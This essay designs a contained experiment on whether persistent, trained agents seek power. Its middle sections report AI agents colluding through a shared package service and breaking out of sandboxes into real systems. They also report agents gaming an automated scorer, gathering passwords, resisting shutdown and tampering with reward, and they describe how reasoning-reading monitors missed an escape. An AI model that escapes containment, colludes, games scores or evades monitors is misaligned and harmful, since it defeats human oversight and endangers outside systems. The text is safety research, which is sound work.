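All 276 agents can train at once, and the 8 attempts in each update can run at once. But the episodes have to run in order, because each one starts with the workshop as the previous one left it, and each update has to wait for its attempts to finish.

If each attempt generates 50 tokens per second, ten episodes of 5,000 tokens take about 17 minutes, and 200 updates take 2.3 days. With million-token episodes, the same training takes 463 days. Buying more chips to run more attempts doesn't shorten the training.

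NVIDIA's *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* describes a faster way to generate text, in which a drafter proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. This made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times faster for models with 8 billion parameters. At best, that reduces 463 days to 257, so anyone who wants million-token episodes will probably have to accept fewer updates or shorter chains.

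### How much can an agent learn from one score?

Long episodes also give the agent little to learn from. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a single result. That result provides at most 1 bit, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds about half the time. Ord concludes that long reasoning problems provide less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and long agentic tasks less than 1 bit per million.

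In the workshop, each agent trains on 200 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 episodes. If each episode ends in a pass or a fail, the agent receives at most 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, of feedback over its whole training. Episodes of a million tokens cost hundreds of times more than episodes of 5,000 without raising this limit.

Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may learn less than the maximum from either kind of training. Much internet text isn't worth learning, whereas the result of attempting a task is nearly always relevant to learning that task. Scores for partial success can carry more information than pass or fail, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. For example, a count of bridges carries 2 bits if an episode is equally likely to end with zero, one, two or three.

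Training may still be able to give an agent its goal despite the low ceiling. Picking one goal out of 23 takes less than 5 bits, and pretraining already supplies concepts such as "bridge". Teaching the agent to invest is probably harder. Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning is good at teaching narrow skills and poor at teaching broad ones. If so, agents may learn to manage timber very well without being able to apply what they learned to clay.

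The cost also depends on how many attempts the agent makes at each task. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, explain that with some common training methods, a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Similarly, if an agent invests in building the machine in only 5% of attempts, 66% of groups of 8 contain no attempt that built it, so training can't compare building it with not building it. With 64 attempts per group, this falls to 4%, but the experiment costs eight times as much.

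### Building a world that lasts

For the small model, the workshop could cost more than the computing. SemiAnalysis reports that replicas of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks, each with a prompt and a way to grade the result, mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. If each of the 23 goals needed ten tasks, the tasks would cost $46,000 to $460,000 in total.

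Those prices are for commercial environments that imitate real software. A workshop described in text, where a program counts bridges, should be much cheaper, and the experimenter can write code to vary the maps and materials automatically. But the interviewees' main concern was that models find ways to get high scores without doing the task, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to check for this. Bugs that allow this are more expensive in a persistent environment. If a bug lets an agent duplicate timber in episode 1, the extra timber is still there in episode 10, so testers have to work through whole chains of episodes.

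AI developers spend far more than this. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American companies sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data, only part of which is environments. Environments are still a small expense next to computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and even the $419 million version of the experiment would cost only about 2% of that. For a university group, only the first row of the table looks realistic.

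Persistence also makes ordinary software faults more expensive. If 1% of episodes hit a fault that corrupts the workshop, about 10% of ten-episode chains are affected, and about 39% of fifty-episode chains. Regular backups let the experimenter repeat the damaged episode without restarting the chain. The experimenter should restore a backup only after a software fault. If an agent burns its own timber in episode 2, that mistake belongs in the data, and replacing the chain would make agents look more careful than they are.

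### Where to save

The least damaging way to save money is to train fewer copies for each goal. With one random seed per goal instead of three, the experiment needs 92 runs instead of 276, and the training bill for Qwen3-8B falls to about $9,000. If agents with the same goal behave as similarly as the earlier example assumed, this reduces the evidence only from the equivalent of 27 independent agents to 23. But the experimenter would lose the other benefits of extra seeds, such as exposing unusual training runs.

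Reducing the number of goals is a much worse way to save money. Using 10 goals instead of 23 would cut the cost by 57%, or about $15,000, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a preference shared by 75% of goals from 80% to 24%.

Smaller models aren't always cheaper. Thinking Machines charges more for generation and training with Qwen3.5-4B than with Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B costs nearly a fifth less than Qwen3-8B despite being larger, because it uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. A model too weak to pass the planning checks would also waste the whole training budget.

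Simpler worlds reduce every cost. Agents need fewer tokens to describe and manage a workshop with three materials than one with thirty. But a simpler world offers fewer kinds of power that were absent from training, and an agent can more easily take complete control of it.

The experimenter can also make testing cheaper by branching, which means running several continuations from one saved state, like the reruns suggested earlier for training. The saved state must include the workshop, the agent's notes and context, and the memories of any other agents. To measure how often an agent buys clay, the experimenter could run the practice episodes once, save everything, and repeat only the decision 50 times.

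Branching also reduces the number of episodes needed to measure the value of a decision. Suppose an agent can build the earlier machine at the start of episode 11 in a chain of 20. Building it then gains 0.8 units by the end of the chain. With the same random variation in rewards as before, the standard deviation is about 2.2 for totals over whole chains and about 1.6 for totals over the last ten episodes from one saved state. The experimenter therefore needs about half as many continuations as whole chains for the same precision, and each continuation is half as long. That cuts the number of episodes to about a quarter, plus the ten needed to reach the decision.

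However, all the continuations share one history. Fifty decisions in a workshop full of timber don't show what the agent would do in an empty one. The experimenter should therefore branch from many different chains and treat continuations from the same state as related.

Branching also requires a world that the experimenter can copy exactly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* contrasts coding, where a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a project, with running a business or winning an election, which nobody can replay from the same starting point. A simulated workshop is easy to copy unless it includes live websites or human trading partners, because the experimenter can't reset people's memories.

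## What could go wrong, and how could the experiment be contained?

Every property that makes this test faithful also makes the agent more hazardous. Memory lets the agent continue a plan from one episode to the next, and reusable resources help it carry the plan out. A trained goal can persist when its instructions change, a stake in the outcome gives it a reason to resist being switched off, and a long horizon lets it gain by waiting. Removing these properties would make the experiment safe, but the result would be another short test that leaves the instrumental convergence thesis untested.

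The argument for instrumental convergence still applies when these properties are present only on a small scale. A store of ten planks that lasts until the next episode satisfies the premise about resources just as a data centre does. The experimenter can therefore look for the weakest version of each property that still tests the premise.

### The weakest version of each property

Memory lets an agent spread a harmful plan across several episodes so that no single episode looks alarming. A reviewer who reads only episode 6 may see an agent following a sensible note, and miss why it wrote that note in episode 2. But the experiment only needs to carry over facts that affect later reward, so the experimenter can rebuild the whole computer after each episode and copy across just a list of stock and structures and a note of perhaps 200 words. No program that the agent started then keeps running.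 Tests of cognitive enhancement need longer notes, which someone has to read more closely.

Resources become dangerous when they can be used in ways the experimenter didn't intend. Computing time, passwords and the ability to run code are useful for almost any goal, including goals outside the workshop, while simulated timber can be used only in ways the workshop's program allows. The argument for instrumental convergence requires only that a resource be useful inside the environment, so an entry in a ledger is enough. However, an experiment with simulated resources provides no direct evidence about real money or computing power.

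A trained goal is harder to contain than a prompted one because it is copied along with the model's weights, while an operator can delete a prompted goal by editing the prompt. The experimenter can make training safer by choosing a goal that refers only to the workshop and ends with the chain, such as having as many simulated bridges as possible standing after episode 20. The agent may not learn that limit. If it still invests in episode 20, its goal may have no end, so the check in the last episode also matters for safety. The experimenter can also train the goal into an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, and leave the original model unchanged. Removing the adapter then removes the goal.

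An agent that loses something by being shut down has a reason to interfere with whoever can shut it down. Tests of tampering should therefore use only a simulated shutdown, such as a rule that closes the workshop to the bridge builder for two episodes, and the real stop control should stay outside the workshop. If the experimenter uses the real control on a false alarm, they can resume the chain of episodes from a saved state, so the agent loses no bridges and has no instrumental reason to resist. The agent may still resist if it doubts that anyone will restart it.

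A long horizon gives an agent more time to try things. OpenAI describes a model for long tasks that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed computing environment where it ran, while earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The horizon only needs to be long relative to the delay before an investment yields a return, so the experimenter can shorten both. The earlier machine needs a chain of 20 episodes to gain 2.8 units, but one that returns 0.5 units per episode would gain 3 units in nine episodes.

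The properties may be hazardous in combination even when each is weak, so it makes sense to start with worlds that lack one or more of them and run the world with all of them last.

### Persistence that nobody planned

In 2026, agents at OpenAI created a persistent environment that nobody had designed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately, mostly without internet access. They found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

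The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether others had a missing file. Such communication often began when an agent left a note as external memory and other agents noticed it. In early July, heavy use brought the service down, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response didn't yet understand their significance. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI believes the habit began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together.

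Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many were trying to fool the evaluation's automated scorer because their task was impossible. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

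Some of this looks like instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, passwords and information that might help the group. But most of the agents had much the same goal, a passing score, and training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating. The incident is therefore weak evidence about agents with different final goals. It also fits poorly with a drive for self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, often after other agents had sought them out for having little budget left.

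The main lesson for the workshop is that a reset may not erase everything. If agents in the resetting worlds find a log or cache that survives, those worlds are persistent and no longer work as controls. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that persistence makes no difference. Agents that leave notes for one another are also no longer independent, which would undermine the count of 23 goals. One check is to plant a random code in each episode and search for it in later episodes and other runs. This detects only direct copying, so the experimenter should also list every place where an agent can write and confirm that each is empty when the next episode begins.

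Impossible tasks made the incident at OpenAI worse. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, agents took shortcuts most often when no honest route worked. A workshop agent should always have a permitted way to make progress, and it should be able to report that it is stuck and stop without a penalty.

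### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent. Anthropic had told Claude models in cybersecurity evaluations that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in four incidents they broke into real systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly said it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran it from points in the record with clearer evidence, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved almost the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

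Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company responded. It paused some evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It also moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to confirm that a sandbox is closed and that each task can be solved. Their prompts should use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false.

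OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the Hugging Face attack, paused some training and strengthened its isolation. It had already been monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If monitoring also added 20% to the cost of generating and rereading text in the small version of the workshop, the earlier estimate of $27,000 would rise by about $3,400.

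In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The proposals include automatic pauses and records that nobody can alter, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not later use. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run.

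Despite the changes made in August, a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation on 20 September through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds, without relying on each experiment to shut itself down.

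When OpenAI resumed training in October, it cut off internet access. It had earlier kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, but Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warned against relying on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now has strong models repeatedly try to reach the internet or contact agents that should be isolated from them, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

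These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their measures, and common practice is still developing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development itself, but the institute wants to help establish good practice, not impose requirements.

### Should anyone train dangerous agents for study?

A positive result would mean the experimenter had produced an agent with a potentially dangerous tendency, even though the workshop doesn't train agents to seek power. The experiment therefore raises the same questions as research that produces such agents deliberately.

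The main argument for this research is that it allows controlled comparisons, which accidents don't. After its incidents, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. To study one suspected cause of misbehaviour, it trained a large model on 80 real environments where models could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to leave its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before that training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

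This is good evidence that training in environments that reward cheating can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim it is the only cause. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the dangerous model never had working tools. An agent with a known tendency also lets researchers check whether a monitor or a remedy works. Without such an agent, they have to wait for a failure in a system that people already use.

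An obvious objection is that someone could copy the agent's weights and connect it to real tools. For a small model trained to build simulated bridges, the added danger is modest, because anyone can already train openly available models of that size to do worse. The objection is much stronger for a frontier model, especially one that has learned to strengthen its own position over long periods. In that case, storing the weights securely is as important as containing the agent during the test.

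Others may also imitate the experiment with larger models and weaker precautions. From a clear positive result, they could learn which combination of memory, resources and training produces power-seeking. Developers are already working on most of these features, including training across episodes, because they make agents more useful. Keeping the experiment secret would therefore do little to prevent someone from combining them, and would deprive other developers of the warning. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, statistics and containment failures, but share the weights only with researchers who can store them safely.

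Published transcripts of agents resisting shutdown could also end up in the text that trains later models. Tice and colleagues found that extra stories of misaligned AI had only a small effect, which did not last through further safety training. This suggests that a few more transcripts would add little risk, at least for choices made in words. The experimenter can reduce the risk further by publishing only summaries of most runs and putting a standard marker in any published transcripts, so that developers can filter them out.

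The agents' output can also spread inside a laboratory, where developers often use one model to write or grade training data for another. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants training systems to identify every such use of a misaligned model, so that staff can remove its effects if necessary. In the workshop, a ban on such use is enough, because nobody needs the bridge builder's text for anything else.

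### Precautions for the workshop

The most effective precaution may be to give the agent no ability to run code. Instead, it can write commands such as "buy clay", and a simple program ignores any that aren't on a fixed list. The agent then needs no browser, package service or connection to other agents. This rules out experiments in which agents invent software tools, but the main test needs only a few choices about materials.

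Simulated resources limit the damage an agent can do, but being told that the world is simulated may change how the agent behaves. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. An agent might take clay it would leave alone if real people needed it, so the test could overstate its interest in power. The prompt should say truthfully that the workshop is a simulation and that its rules still apply. The experimenter can then ask copies of the agent what they believe about the workshop, and compare the choices of those that treat it as a game with those of the rest.

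The experiment should start with agents trained from scratch, then move to small language models, and only then to larger ones. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations. Starting small also saves money, but good behaviour by a small model isn't evidence that a larger one is safe, since the small model may be unable to find a way out. At each size, the containment should work even if the agent tries to escape.

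The experimenter should write the stopping rules before training begins, because a warning is tempting to explain away halfway through an expensive run. The rules also have to allow for false alarms. The 276 agents train on about 4.4 million episodes in total, so a monitor that raises one false alarm per 100,000 episodes would raise about 44. If any alarm ended the experiment, a false one would almost certainly end it. It is better to pause the affected run at every alarm, and to stop all runs once a reviewer confirms an attempt to reach something outside the workshop.

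Stopping a run can also distort the training and the results. An interrupted chain earns less reward, so counting it in training may teach the agent to hide from the monitor. Leaving the chain out of the update weakens that pressure but doesn't remove it, because the agent still earns reward for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Anthropic similarly modified its classifier for training to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. The analysis of the results should keep stopped agents in the data as a separate category. Replacing them would leave only agents that didn't try to get out or whose attempts went unnoticed.

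Monitors can fail when they rely too much on what an agent writes. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour. In the workshop, the most dependable way to detect a problem is to record every command outside the permitted list, whatever explanation the agent gives.

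Independent reviewers matter because the people running an experiment may not look in the right place. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, points out that the company began reviewing its evaluation records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, although the earliest incident then known was about three months old. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 records also missed an incident from January, which the company found while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such investigations should establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

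A university group could ask researchers from another institution to approve the design and stopping rules, and give them full transcripts and the authority to halt a run. Reviewers who see only a final summary could not find an unexpected message between two runs. The outside researchers should also review the results of each stage before the experiment moves to a larger model.

When the experiment ends, the experimenter has to decide what to do with the adapters, the notes and the saved workshops. Deleting everything immediately would prevent leaks but also stop anyone from checking a surprising result. Anthropic could rerun its models from points in the incident records only because it still had the weights. A sensible rule is to keep the material offline for a fixed period, limit access to named people, and then delete every copy unless the reviewers ask for an extension. An experimenter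 who uses another company's training service also needs that company to confirm the deletion.

### Could the experiment wrong the agent?

The experimenters deliberately give agents something to lose and then threaten to take it away. Whether this could wrong the agents depends on what makes a being matter morally.

Many philosophers think that only beings with feelings can be harmed. On this view, a stake in the functional sense raises no moral concern by itself, because an agent can act to prevent a loss without suffering from it, as a chess program does when it protects its king. The experiment would then be wrong only if the underlying model could suffer. A report of distress would be weak evidence that it did, since language models learn from so much human writing about distress.

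Others hold that a being can have interests without feelings if it has lasting desires that events can satisfy or frustrate. The experiment is more troubling on this view, because a trained goal that guides planning over many episodes is closer to such a desire than a sentence in a prompt is. The most faithful version of the test would therefore also be the most likely to wrong the agent. Defenders of this view still have to explain which goals count, or else extend moral concern to thermostats and simple game-playing programs.

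The number of subjects is also unclear. Training involves 441,600 separate passes through a chain, but only 276 sets of trained weights, all based on one original model. The count could be any of these three numbers, depending on whether a subject is a pass, a set of weights or the original model. If each pass counts, even a small chance that it matters morally is multiplied many times.

Given this uncertainty, some people favour precautions that take little effort, even before settling whether the agents matter morally. Critics worry that this would encourage people to attribute feelings to software and make them reluctant to switch off a dangerous system. These risks are low as long as concern for the agent never delays an emergency stop.

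Several precautions would also improve the experiment. The prompt can state a loss as a number of bridges and leave out threats and descriptions of fear, which might lead the model to imitate a frightened character. The experiment can use only as many runs as the statistics require. It is harder to decide whether to delete the agent. Someone who thinks it has an interest in continuing would prefer to store its weights indefinitely, but the risk of a leak is a reason to destroy them. Secure offline storage for a small bridge builder costs little and leaves that decision open, but if the agent were more capable, the danger to other people would be a strong reason to delete it.
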